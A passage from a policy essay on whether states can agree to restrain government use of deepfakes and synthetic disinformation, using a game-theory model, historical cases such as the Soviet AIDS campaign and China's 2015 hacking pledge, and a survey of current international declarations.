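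The temptation to cheat may depend on who decides. In the podcast *How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Lostri, Byman and colleagues, 2024), the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian worried most about people with a mission to complete in 24 or 48 hours, who will use any tool that works without thinking through the consequences. An American military leader whom Byman and colleagues interviewed for their 2024 report said that presidents think a lot about precedent, while "subordinates tend to be more focused on objectives." But a president who faces an election in a month, or an advancing army, may not care much about what other states will feel free to do in ten years.

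Doubt about what other states are doing is probably the hardest temptation to remove. Subrahmanian told Lostri that unless the United States knew all its adversaries would agree not to use deepfakes, it might be wise to keep them as an option. A Russian official could make the same argument. Doubt helped prevent gas warfare in the 1940s because unprepared commanders assumed the enemy was better equipped. With deepfakes, doubt encourages their use, because a government that suspects its rival of already spreading them in secret sees no mutual restraint to protect.

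### Should democracies keep the option?

Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian put five invented scenarios to six people with experience of defence and technology, including retired generals, a former intelligence chief and a former White House lawyer. In the hardest scenario, a dictator is planning to murder a minority that makes up about 15 per cent of the population, and the dictator's intelligence chief wants to take over and stop it. The question is whether Western spies should release a deepfake they have made, in which the dictator boasts of looting the treasury and calls the majority stupid.

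Only one of the six was more or less against deepfakes in all circumstances. The others wanted strict limits but would not rule them out in advance, and the group broadly supported using them against an immediate threat. One corporate leader proposed a no-first-use policy that would let a government respond in kind. Under such a policy, Ukraine could have answered the deepfake of Zelensky with many deepfakes of Putin.

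The case for democratic use rests on situations like the genocide scenario, where a lie might save many lives and the alternatives are sending troops or doing nothing. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024) add in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* that false orders might stop soldiers from invading a defenceless neighbour. Democracies have used similar deceptions before. During the Cold War, American intelligence sent East Germany's trading partners forged letters in which the trade ministry seemed to say it could no longer accept their orders. The East Germans had to write to every customer because they didn't know which ones had received the forgery.

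Their reasons for general restraint are mostly practical. A fake may fail because a dictator can correctly call it a foreign plot and gain support from the insult. Or it may work too well, and the target may speed up an invasion or purge the officers it incriminated. Nobody can be sure of keeping a fake from a wider audience. If the U.S. government made a clip that falsely showed a minority abroad under attack, it could terrify members of that minority in the United States, who might then lobby the government because they believed the clip.

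The secret will probably come out too, possibly through the people who ran the operation. Byman points out that an agency might want credit, or a bigger budget, for having fooled Putin. Exposure would give people more reason to doubt the government's true statements, even on unrelated subjects such as vaccines, and foreign officials caught in real scandals could blame a Western deepfake. The United States has taken this kind of risk before. It reportedly used a vaccination programme in Pakistan to check whether Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound, and people trusted later health campaigns less.

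The rare exceptions are awkward for a government that wants others to accept a norm, though each is sensible enough on its own. Any state can invoke an exception for genocide by alleging genocide, as Moscow did against Ukraine to justify its 2022 invasion. A state can get around a no-first-use rule by claiming that the other side started it, and when the fakes are covert, both sides may sincerely believe the other went first.

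### A promise between two states

A simple model from game theory helps to show when a promise like this could hold. In the model, two governments choose every year whether to spread synthetic disinformation against each other. From best to worst, a government's payoffs are T if it cheats while the other refrains, R if both refrain, P if both cheat, and S if it refrains while the other cheats (T > R > P > S). If they made the choice only once, both would cheat, because cheating gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, and each would get P when both could have had R.

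States that deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to hold back. Suppose both refrain until one catches the other cheating, after which both use fakes permanently. Let q be the chance that the other side detects cheating with enough confidence to act on it. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much a government cares about next year compared with this year. If d is 0.9, ten points next year are worth nine now. A leader who may soon lose office has a lower d.

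Cheating brings an extra T−R this year. If the other side catches it, the cheat then loses R−P every year from next year on. Next year's loss counts as d·(R−P) today, the following year's as d²·(R−P), and so on, and the whole series adds up to d·(R−P)/(1−d). Since this happens only with probability q, a government does better to refrain when

d·q·(R−P)/(1−d) ≥ T−R.

A government that gets away with cheating faces the same choice the next year, so the condition also applies to a government that plans to cheat every year.

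With invented payoffs of T=5, R=3 and P=1, cheating gains a government 2 points now (T−R) and puts 2 points a year at risk afterward (R−P). A patient government, with d=0.9, values that future stream at 18 points today, so a detection chance q of about 0.11 is enough to deter it. For an impatient government, with d=0.6, the stream is worth only 3 points, and q has to reach about 0.67.

If P rises to 2.5 and d stays at 0.6, the future loss shrinks to 0.75 points against a gain of 2, so even certain detection would not deter the state. Retaliation might barely hurt a state because its censors remove most foreign fakes, its public believes nothing anyway, or it is in a war that is already doing it far more harm. Patience helps only partly, since at d = 0.9 the state would refrain only if q, the chance of detection, were at least 0.44.

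Investigators also make mistakes. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, give an example from cyber security. Before the 2018 American midterms, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The intruders turned out to be hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to simulate a Russian attack. Let f be the chance each year that such a false alarm ends cooperation although nobody has cheated. The condition becomes

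d·(q−f)·(R−P)/(1−d(1−f)) ≥ T−R.

False alarms weaken restraint in two ways. First, cheating raises the chance of a breakdown by only q−f, from f to q. Second, the cooperation that cheating puts at risk is worth less because a false alarm may destroy it anyway, so the denominator of the fraction grows. With the first set of payoffs, each percentage point of false alarms raises the required q by two points.

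| Weight on next year (d) | Payoff if both use fakes (P) | False alarms a year (f) | Detection needed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0 | No q is enough |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.94 |

At f=0.1 the agreement would also collapse after ten years on average, even if both governments behaved perfectly.

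### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the victim will retaliate in kind. That follows if P is better than S, but for a democracy P may not be better. In their 2023 brief, Byman and colleagues advised democratic governments not to answer deepfake propaganda in kind, because "fighting fire with fire will burn democratic societies far more". A government that accepts this advice would rather be the only target of fakes than have both sides use them. Its threat to retaliate in kind is then not credible, and a rival who knows this can collect T every year. Sanctions or the expulsion of diplomats would be more credible threats, and in the model they would work like a lower P for the cheat.

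Ending cooperation for good is also harsher than anything real governments do. If they used fakes against each other for five years after an exposure and then went back to restraint, the patient government in the first example would need a q of about 0.27 to keep to the agreement, up from 0.11. But a false alarm would then suspend the agreement for five years instead of ending it, which could easily be worth the weaker deterrence.

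There are also more than two states, so a victim has to work out which one attacked it. Baliga and colleagues model several possible attackers and one victim, who wants to punish the right one. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack more safely. The GRU took advantage of this when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. If Russia spread more fakes, China or the Emirates would find it easier to spread theirs. Baliga and colleagues also show that better detection can backfire if it mostly turns up attacks whose author is hard to identify. AI companies and researchers now expose many operations of this kind. In the model, the victim may do best to retaliate less after such ambiguous cases.

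Different parts of a government also weigh the future differently. An officer with 48 hours to complete a mission has a much lower d (the weight given to future consequences) than the foreign ministry, and the decision may be made without consulting the ministry.

Finally, the model holds the payoffs fixed, whereas a norm works partly by changing them. Officials who would feel ashamed to order a fake, or who feared their colleagues' contempt, would get less out of cheating. If their payoff from cheating (T) fell below their payoff from mutual restraint (R), they would refrain even with no chance of detection (q = 0). When a White House aide called nuclear strikes on North Vietnam "virtually unthinkable" in 1967, his judgment did not rest on the chance of detection.

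## What happened when states tried to curb covert lying and spying before?

Governments have tried before to stop each other from lying and spying abroad, and the results are a better guide than a model with invented payoffs. Three attempts are relevant to synthetic disinformation. In 1936 a group of states agreed on a treaty against false radio broadcasts. In 1987 the United States pressed the Soviet Union to drop a story that American scientists had created AIDS. In 2015 China promised not to hack American companies for commercial gain. The Chinese promise was about theft, but it is relevant because hackers, like the makers of fakes, work in secret and often through contractors whom a government can disown.

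### A treaty against false broadcasts

Radio let a government speak directly to people in another country, whose own government could do little to stop it. Germany and the Soviet Union in particular used it for aggressive propaganda. The League of Nations responded with a treaty, as part of a wider effort at "moral disarmament" after the First World War. Envoys of twenty-eight states agreed to it in Geneva, according to the text published as the League of Nations' *Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937).

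Article 3 contains the main duty. Each government promised to prohibit, and if necessary stop without delay, any transmission from its territory that was likely to harm "good international understanding" through incorrect statements. The duty applied if the error "is or ought to be known to the persons responsible for the broadcast". If a mistake came to light only afterwards, the government had to have the station correct it as soon as possible. Article 4 also required governments to ensure, especially in a crisis, that the people responsible for international news had verified it by all means in their power. Baade describes this as a duty to fact-check.

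On paper, the treaty removed the need to prove that a government had ordered a lie, which lawyers still struggle to do. Article 6 required governments to impose the rules on private stations as well as their own, so a victim only had to show where a broadcast came from and that it was false. Breaches were also easy to notice, since anyone with a receiver could hear them.

The treaty gave nobody the job of listening for violations. If governments could not settle a dispute through diplomacy, Article 7 required them to take it to arbitration or a court. Any party could leave the treaty with a year's notice, and the treaty did not apply to a country's colonies unless that country declared that it did.

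Germany, Italy and Japan never signed the treaty. The Soviet Union signed but did not ratify it. The United States cooperated but did not join because its constitution protects free speech so strongly. Twenty-two states joined, among them Britain, France, India and Chile. Critics said at the time that the states likely to ratify would not have used such broadcasts anyway, and they were largely right. The treaty played no significant role before or during the Second World War.

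During the Cold War, the Soviet Union jammed Western radio signals and accused stations such as Radio Free Europe of interfering in the internal affairs of the communist countries they broadcast to. In 1982, nearly half a century after signing, it ratified the Convention and called on other states to do the same. Australia, France and Britain responded by formally withdrawing from the Convention.

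Baade found an internal East German paper from 1984 that explains the communist governments' interest in the Convention. It recommended joining because the Convention could help in the struggle against "subversive propaganda" from the West. According to the paper, East Germany would not need to change any law or practice. The communist governments wanted to use the Convention against foreign news, including accurate news, and every one that joined entered a reservation to keep the International Court of Justice from ruling on its own conduct.

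More than thirty states, including Russia, still belong to the Convention. Baade found that no state had ever applied it, and that Sweden was apparently the only one to write it into national law after 1945.

The 1953 Convention on the International Right of Correction is more modest. If a foreign news agency's report is false or distorted and could damage a government's prestige or its relations with other states, that government can send its own version to the member states where the report appeared. Those states must pass it on to the press whatever they think of the facts, and if they don't, the UN Secretary-General publicises it. The procedure requires no finding of guilt, and it applies even when the report comes from a country outside the treaty. But only seventeen states have joined, and nobody has used this treaty either. Governments can now publish a reply online in minutes, so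 they have little need of it.

Baade also applied the 1936 Convention to a modern case. In January 2016 a 13-year-old Russian-German girl named Lisa went missing in Berlin for about thirty hours. Russian outlets reported her relatives' claim that foreigners had abducted and raped her and that the police refused to act. The police learned from her phone that she had been at a friend's home. Hundreds of people demonstrated outside the German chancellery, and the German and Russian foreign ministers quarrelled in public. Baade concludes that RT and Sputnik did not breach Article 3, because they reported the relatives' claims and, later, the official denials. They distorted the story through selection and framing. Baade would keep such distortion legal because a ban would be too easy to abuse, and the Soviet ratification suggests that this caution is justified.

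The Convention's record shows that a well-drafted text achieves little when no party is prepared to act on breaches, even if they are easy to hear. It doesn't prove that a ban on official lying can never work, because the governments the Convention was aimed at were not parties to it when it mattered.

### The AIDS story

In July 1983, the year after the Soviet Union ratified the Broadcasting Convention, the Indian newspaper *Patriot* printed an anonymous letter from a supposed American scientist, claiming that the Pentagon had created the virus that causes AIDS at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. The newspaper often carried material from the KGB, the Soviet security service. The claim got little attention for two years, until the official Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* picked it up and it spread around the world. According to *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*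 (Schoen and Lamb, 2012), in 1987 alone the claim appeared more than forty times in the Soviet-controlled press, and outlets in over eighty countries repeated it in thirty languages.

Historians now have good evidence that the KGB was behind a campaign to persuade foreigners that AIDS came from a secret American weapons experiment. The Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"* publishes a September 1985 cable in which the KGB asked Bulgaria's security service for help. The East German security service, the Stasi, also helped, under the codename "Denver". The campaign made much use of a study by Jakob Segal, a Soviet-East German biologist, which was handed out as a brochure at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe in 1986. Segal always said that the research was his own idea, and the files that might show whether this was true are among the 90 per cent of the Stasi's foreign intelligence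 records that disappeared in 1989 and 1990. *Disinformation Squared* traces the myth's earliest identifiable contributors to the West, so the KGB did not invent all of it.

Besides hurting America's reputation, the lie could lead to the deaths of people who believed it, which is unusual for an influence operation. The Wilson Center article cites research in the United States and South Africa that links belief in AIDS conspiracies to risky sex, avoiding HIV tests and not keeping up with treatment. Those studies show an association, so we can't tell from them how many people the KGB's version harmed.

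### The Working Group

No treaty binding both countries forbade the campaign, so the United States relied on exposing it. The Active Measures Working Group, which the State Department had led since 1981, brought together officials from the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon and the US Information Agency, which ran American public diplomacy. "Active measures" was the Soviet term for covert influence operations. The members met part-time and had no budget of their own. They concentrated on forgeries and falsehoods that they could disprove with unclassified or declassified evidence, and they tried not to exaggerate. They published their findings, briefed journalists and travelled to the countries where the stories were spreading.

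For years, exposing fakes had no visible effect on Soviet behaviour. The group detected four Soviet forgeries in 1980 and twelve in 1983. Early in 1987, after the group had been exposing fakes for about six years, the Soviet Union began a new campaign blaming the CIA for the mass suicide at Jonestown in Guyana.

The group's next report, the US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), had a cartoon from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on its cover. The cartoon showed Pentagon "specialists" handling a beaker of the AIDS virus. The report came out in October, as the two governments were preparing a summit where they hoped to sign a treaty on nuclear missiles in Europe. In Moscow on 23 October, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, held up a marked copy in front of the US secretary of state, George Shultz, and complained that it was "nourishing hatred" for the Soviet Union. Shultz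 had not read the report, but he refused to apologise for it and told Gorbachev that the AIDS story was "bum dope".

A week later the Soviet Union promised to disavow the story, and in November Soviet scientists did so in the official media. Soon after the clash, Gorbachev took Charles Wick, the director of the US Information Agency, aside and promised "no more disinformation". In September 1988 Wick and Valentin Falin, head of the Soviet news agency Novosti, agreed to hold regular meetings to deal with complaints, and the two sides later added a fax link so each could quickly protest the other's stories.

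### Why Gorbachev gave way

Schoen and Lamb give the Working Group much of the credit. Their timeline is persuasive, since the retreat came within days of the confrontation and the Soviet press also became milder about the report. But they interviewed the group's members at length and wrote the study to show how a small committee can succeed, and some of their claims for it are too generous, such as the suggestion that it helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union by driving up the cost of disinformation. They are more careful about Gorbachev's motives, conceding that he might have reached the same decision without the group, though later.

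The main rival explanation is that AIDS had reached the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *AIDS in the USSR* (1988), medical experts persuaded the leadership in February 1987 to stop treating AIDS as a disease of the "decadent West". The Politburo approved a national campaign against it that August. A government that wanted its citizens to take the virus seriously had good reason to stop telling them it had escaped from an American laboratory. Soviet scientists had never much liked the story, either. An April opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) noted that Viktor Zhdanov, the country's leading AIDS specialist, had openly rejected the idea that the United States made the virus.

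Fear of the epidemic does not explain the timing, though. On 27 August 1987, the month the campaign against AIDS began, the US State Department sent all its embassies a cable, *AIDS Disinformation* (1987), about the story's latest appearances in the Soviet media. That same year, the KGB told its Bulgarian colleagues that the operation was going well. For some months, the KGB went on blaming the Pentagon for the disease while the Soviet health authorities were fighting it.

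The epidemic probably mattered because it gave the United States something to withhold. Soviet doctors wanted to work with foreign researchers, and Washington refused to cooperate on AIDS research while the campaign continued. Washington never made the missile treaty depend on ending the campaign. But Gorbachev wanted the treaty and better relations in general, and a quarrel over a germ-warfare hoax embarrassed the Soviet leadership without serving any of its aims. He was also reforming the country and was more willing than earlier Soviet leaders to overrule the people who ran such campaigns.

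American pressure therefore seems to be why the Soviet Union dropped the story that autumn rather than a year or two later. But Gorbachev already had reasons to give way, and the same pressure probably wouldn't have worked on his predecessors.

### Did it last?

Even at the time, the restraint was only partial, and the KGB continued some disinformation after October 1987. In December 1988 the CIA still thought that ignorance and fear of AIDS abroad gave the Soviet Union opportunities to blame the United States, although it judged that Moscow increasingly wanted international cooperation against the disease. In the Soviet Union's last years, KGB hardliners spread the message that its collapse would endanger the West.

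In 1992 Russia's foreign intelligence service, a successor to the KGB, admitted that the KGB had been involved in the AIDS campaign. States rarely admit to covert influence campaigns so openly, and the new Russian state had little reason to protect the Soviet one. The admission did not stop the story. According to the Wilson Center, Russian outlets recycled it during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, this time accusing the United States, Britain and apartheid South Africa of creating the virus as a weapon to kill Africans. In 2018 Russian media made similar charges about an American-funded laboratory in Georgia, and the French edition of Sputnik repeated Segal's original claim about Fort Detrick.

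The old story had also proved hard to retract. The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver”* summarises the historian Douglas Selvage's finding that the campaign worked even better than the KGB and the Stasi had first expected. Soviet scientists disavowed the claim in November 1987, but they could not reach everyone who had read it in thirty languages.

The American side lost interest too. Shultz returned from Moscow irritated that the report had caused so much friction. According to one well-placed source, he ordered the department not to produce another, and Congress had to give the job to the US Information Agency.

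### China's promise on commercial hacking

By 2013 American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs, prices and negotiating plans. That February the security firm Mandiant published evidence linking one active group of hackers to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers with hacking companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. The officers were unlikely ever to stand trial, and China denied the accusations.

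Sanctions were a more serious threat. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the assets of people behind major cyberattacks and of companies that knowingly profited from stolen trade secrets. At the end of August, less than a month before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit, the *Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks.

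On 25 September 2015, US President Barack Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking in order to help its own companies compete. They also set up a hotline for complaints and regular talks between ministers. That November, the leaders of the G20 group of major economies endorsed the same principle.

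The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers, whom American officials believed to be Chinese, had taken records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. The pledge would not have forbidden this, and the United States would not have accepted one that did, since its own agencies do the same kind of work.

A pledge that depends on a spy's purpose is hard to enforce. Investigators can show that a hacker copied the plans for a jet engine, but the theft broke the pledge only if the plans were meant to help a company compete. If the army wanted them to assess a rival's aircraft, the pledge did not forbid the theft. In April 2016 Admiral Michael Rogers, who directed the National Security Agency, told senators that Chinese hackers were still getting into American companies and that it was too early to say whether they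 were doing so for commercial gain.

### Did the pledge cause the fall?

Chinese hacking of companies fell. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported on 72 groups that it believed to be based in China. It had counted 60 network break-ins by these groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016.

But most of the decline came too early for the pledge to have caused it. FireEye dated the start to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the announcement. Its analysts pointed to American indictments, public exposure and changes inside China, where Xi was reorganising the army, tightening control of its hacking units and fighting corruption, presumably including officers' theft of secrets for private clients. FireEye also thought that the remaining hackers had become more selective and were still getting into corporate networks, so losses may not have fallen as much as the number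 of break-ins.

Another security firm, CrowdStrike, had reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its customers in the three weeks after the pledge, starting the very next day. Five of the targets were technology companies and two were drug makers, none of them obvious targets for military spies. Three weeks may have been too short for an order to reach every unit, but the attempts show that the pledge did not stop the hacking immediately.

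These figures come from companies that see only their own customers' networks and can't easily tell a hacker who has become more careful from one who has stopped. Still, two competing firms and, later, American officials all described a real decline. The pledge and the threat of sanctions most likely reinforced a change that Xi wanted anyway, and perhaps made it last somewhat longer.

The decline did not last long. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three people from a Chinese security company, Boyusec, with hacking firms that included Siemens. One theft, of satellite navigation designs from the American company Trimble, took place a few months after the pledge. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it, so China could say that it had kept its word. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior adviser at the National Security Agency, said that China was breaking the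 agreement but that attacks had dropped dramatically after it.

In December 2018 the United States charged two more hackers, who it said worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and Britain joined it in accusing China of breaking its promises. By then much of the hacking had passed from the army to that ministry and its contractors, who were harder to trace. The trade war with the United States also left Beijing with less to gain from keeping the promise, although the Boyusec case shows that some of the theft happened before American tariffs on Chinese goods began in July 2018.

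### What the better results had in common

The pressure on Gorbachev and Xi did more good than the 1936 treaty, although neither case produced a lasting norm. The Americans made specific demands of both men. Gorbachev had to drop one story that scientists could show to be false, and Xi had to stop hacking for one purpose, but neither had to give up propaganda or espionage as a whole. The treaty protected "good international understanding", a term so broad that the Soviet Union could claim to be defending it by silencing Radio Free Europe.

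The demands also came shortly before an event the other leader wanted. Gorbachev's summit was six weeks away, and Xi's state visit was less than four weeks away. A foreign ministry that makes the same complaint when it has nothing to offer or withhold will probably get the usual denial.

Both leaders could back down without confessing. Soviet scientists disavowed the AIDS story, and nobody in Moscow had to say that the KGB had spread it. Xi maintained that the Chinese government did not steal commercial secrets, so he could promise not to steal them without admitting anything. Not having to confess makes it easier for a government to stop, but it weakens the norm, because a government that has never admitted doing something has not accepted that it was wrong.

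Fear of retaliation in kind played almost no part. The United States used sanctions, research cooperation and the prospect of better relations, and did not threaten to spread a hoax about a Soviet virus or to steal Chinese companies' designs. It said it did not do such things. The CIA had forged letters to East Germany's trading partners, but the claim was true enough that the promises required Washington to change very little. The American experience is encouraging for democracies that don't want to answer fakes with fakes, but less so for poorer countries. Many of the people who read that the Pentagon had made AIDS to kill Africans were Africans, and their governments had no comparable leverage over Moscow.

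Someone also had to keep checking whether states kept their promises. In the Chinese case, security companies went on counting break-ins because their customers paid them to, so the return of the hacking was public within a couple of years. Nobody had a commercial reason to keep track of Soviet lies. The Working Group declined from 1988, after Moscow had promised to stop, and was effectively defunct before the Soviet Union collapsed. The US Information Agency later redirected the money for its two disinformation specialists. One of them, Todd Leventhal, continued to warn about old Soviet stories that were still circulating, including the AIDS one, until he left the government in 1996.

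## What have states promised so far, and what does the law already forbid?

No treaty bans synthetic disinformation by name. The closest is the 1936 broadcasting convention, to which only a limited number of states belong. Over the past decade, though, governments have accepted many non-binding texts on cyber operations, disinformation and AI. Most of these commit governments only to resist disinformation from others. A few call on governments not to spread their own, usually in one clause of a long document about human rights, and some of those clauses are broader than a ban on synthetic disinformation would be.

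### Resisting other people's lies

In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, recommended eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Two of them directly restrict a government's own hackers. A state should not damage critical infrastructure in breach of its legal obligations, and it should not attack other countries' cyber emergency response teams. Most of the rest concern cooperation, such as answering requests for help and reporting software flaws, and none of the eleven mentions false content.

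The fake Zelensky video of 2022 falls partly within these norms. If the hackers who broke into Ukraine 24 worked for a state, the hack may have violated the infrastructure norm, but only if Ukraine counted the channel as critical infrastructure. Each state decides for itself what counts as critical, according to the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025). Posting the same video on Telegram would have violated none of the eleven norms. The norms are voluntary, and the experts wrote that the norms were not meant to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows.

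Later texts address political interference, but as something done to their signatories. France launched the Paris Call in November 2018 for governments, companies and civic groups to support. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Paris Call*, supporters agree to "strengthen our capacity to prevent malign interference by foreign actors" in elections, but only where the interference involves malicious cyber activities. Canada led the work on this principle with Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, and worded it more broadly. The Government of Canada's *Frequently asked questions* (2020) adds "and disinformation". A government could keep either version of the promise by protecting its own elections while continuing to smear candidates abroad.

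UN members adopted the *Global Digital Compact* in September 2024. Its opening section limits the commitments to "the non-military domain", which leaves out most of the fakes an army would want to make. On disinformation, governments promised to teach media literacy, support independent media and provide reliable information, but they did not promise to stop publishing falsehoods.

In October 2025, twenty-nine governments signed the French Foreign Ministry's *Paris Declaration on Multilateral Action for Information Integrity and Independent Media* (2025). They agreed to treat foreign interference as a matter of national security and to strengthen support for independent journalism. Brazil signed with a reservation about the national security paragraph. The signatories recalled a 2023 declaration that contains a promise to abstain from disinformation, but they did not repeat it.

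The G7 countries and European institutions have taken the same defensive approach. In 2018 the G7 set up a Rapid Response Mechanism for sharing information about foreign interference. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, has a framework for analysing foreign information manipulation and choosing countermeasures. In a draft resolution, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, warned about covert interference by "foreign powers, their proxies or private actors". At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, governments including the United States and China noted that AI could generate deceptive content, but they didn't promise not to use it for that.

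### Not spreading one's own

On 1 April 2022, sixteen days after the Zelensky video, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution asking states to condemn disinformation campaigns and not to conduct or sponsor them at home or abroad (Power Law Africa, *UN Human Rights Council passes resolution on disinformation*, 2022). China called disinformation a common enemy but disassociated itself from the resolution. Venezuela rejected it, alleging that some of its sponsors were themselves behind disinformation campaigns (UN News, *UN’s rights council adopts ‘fake news’ resolution*, 2022).

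The Council repeated the request in 2026 in a resolution that also deals with synthetic media. The draft, the UN Human Rights Council's *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2026), calls on all states to refrain from disinformation campaigns "domestically or transnationally for political or other purposes". It also commissions a study of AI and disinformation, due at the Council's sixty-seventh session, probably early in 2028. The Council adopted the resolution by consensus on 6 July, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* (2026).

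Taken literally, this request already covers everything that a norm against synthetic disinformation would, and much more. It applies equally to disinformation made with AI and with hired actors, and it includes governments that lie to their own people. But a Council resolution is a recommendation, and consensus means only that no member insisted on a vote. Forty states sponsored the draft. Russia, China, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and the United States did not, and neither Russia nor the United States now sits on the Council.

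The sponsors also probably did not mean the resolution literally. It describes disinformation as false information deliberately created to deceive people, either to cause harm or for gain. That describes the Allied deception before D-Day fairly well, and Britain, a sponsor, has surely not renounced deceiving an enemy in wartime. In the preamble, the sponsors express concern about disinformation in armed conflict "when contrary to international humanitarian law", which suggests that they meant to exempt lawful military deception, but the operative request contains no such exception. Governments are unlikely to hold each other to a promise they did not mean literally.

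The most specific promise is in the Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online, which Canada and the Netherlands launched in September 2023 and presented as a step towards international norms (Government of the Netherlands, *Canada and the Netherlands launch the Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online*, 2023). Twenty-eight countries endorsed it, including Germany, Japan, Brazil, Britain and the United States (Digital Policy Alert, *Launched Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online*, 2023). Governments signed up to it individually, unlike the Council's resolution.

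The text, which Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) publishes as the *Global declaration on information integrity online*, names deepfakes as a danger. The signatories commit to abstain from campaigns of deliberate falsehood that have both "the intent and effect" of damaging the justice system or democracy. Requiring both weakens the commitment a great deal, because an accuser would have to prove that a campaign damaged a democratic process as well as that it was meant to, and researchers can seldom show that a fake changed any votes. The commitment does not cover fakes that fail, or fakes that deceive an army, start a bank run or embarrass a dictatorship, which has no democratic process to undermine.

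The American endorsement has had little practical effect. The United States has since closed most of the offices that tracked foreign campaigns, and its armed forces have looked for AI tools to run propaganda overseas. Neither step necessarily breaks the declaration, because it requires so little.

UN officials proposed a broader rule in the Global Principles for Information Integrity (United Nations, 2024), which recommend that states abstain from information operations that wilfully spread disinformation, whether or not the operations have any effect. The officials also noted that states hire public relations firms to run manipulation campaigns, sometimes across borders. No government signed the principles, which are advice that the UN urged governments, companies and others to adopt.

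### Rules for companies and their users

Companies have made more detailed promises than governments. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They agreed to develop ways of tracing such content, to look for it on their services and to respond when they found it. These measures could make a government's fakes less effective, but the accord imposed no duty on governments. It also covered only 2024, so it had expired before anyone faked Talarico's former pupil.

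Labelling rules work in a similar way. The EU's AI Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with some allowance for art and satire. Since September 2025, China has required online services to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Both sets of rules are binding, unlike the promises above, and could lead the public to expect labels.

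Neither the EU's AI Act nor China's rules were written for secret state operations. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. China's rules regulate services for the public in China, but a contractor making fakes about Taiwan has different customers. In *Old Propaganda, New Technology*, a study of how EU law applies to deepfakes in conflicts, Nguyen (2026) concludes that the law is a significant advance but has structural limits, and that governments would have to coordinate internationally.

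Some countries have also made it a crime to spread false information. In the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*, Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues that criminal penalties don't deter anyone when the state itself sponsors the disinformation.

### The UN's new permanent forum

Governments now have a permanent place to discuss adding a rule on deepfakes to the cyber norms. Until 2025, the UN handled cyber security through a series of temporary groups. In July of that year, a working group open to all UN members agreed to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism on ICT (information and communications technology) security. Meyer (2026) explains in *Global Cyber Security* that it works in five-year cycles, with a review conference provisionally set for 2031.

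The working group's report reaffirmed the eleven norms and added none. But in its list of threats, governments noted a "worrying increase in States' malicious use of ICT-enabled covert information campaigns" to influence other states. They adopted the report by consensus, so Russia, China, Iran and the United States have all agreed that covert campaigns by states are a problem, although they have not agreed to stop them.

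The Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Bangladesh raised deepfakes. Pakistan raised disinformation and blamed states as well as other groups, but it asked for "clear international commitments" only to protect infrastructure such as health care, energy and water. Armenia said that governments could develop further norms over time by consensus, according to the UN transcript.

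Much of the session was about procedure. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled two thematic groups to first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. One will work on specific security challenges and the other on helping countries build their defences. South Korea and Germany suggested that the first group start with ransomware and critical infrastructure. China objected to letting the chair choose topics that seemed popular, which it said would turn consensus into a kind of vote. According to the UN transcript of that meeting, Kiribati wanted the Mechanism to "consolidate before we expand", saying that a small delegation can't follow an endless list of subjects.

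Deepfakes are therefore unlikely to be a priority in December. Kiribati has a good point, because governments don't follow the norms they already have. Meyer notes that states seem to plant malicious software widely in each other's power grids and water systems, although the norms are supposed to protect critical infrastructure. ICT4Peace, the Swiss organisation that Meyer advises, has proposed that governments review each other's records, as they do at the Human Rights Council. The Mechanism has no such procedure at present.

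### Why "information security" divides governments

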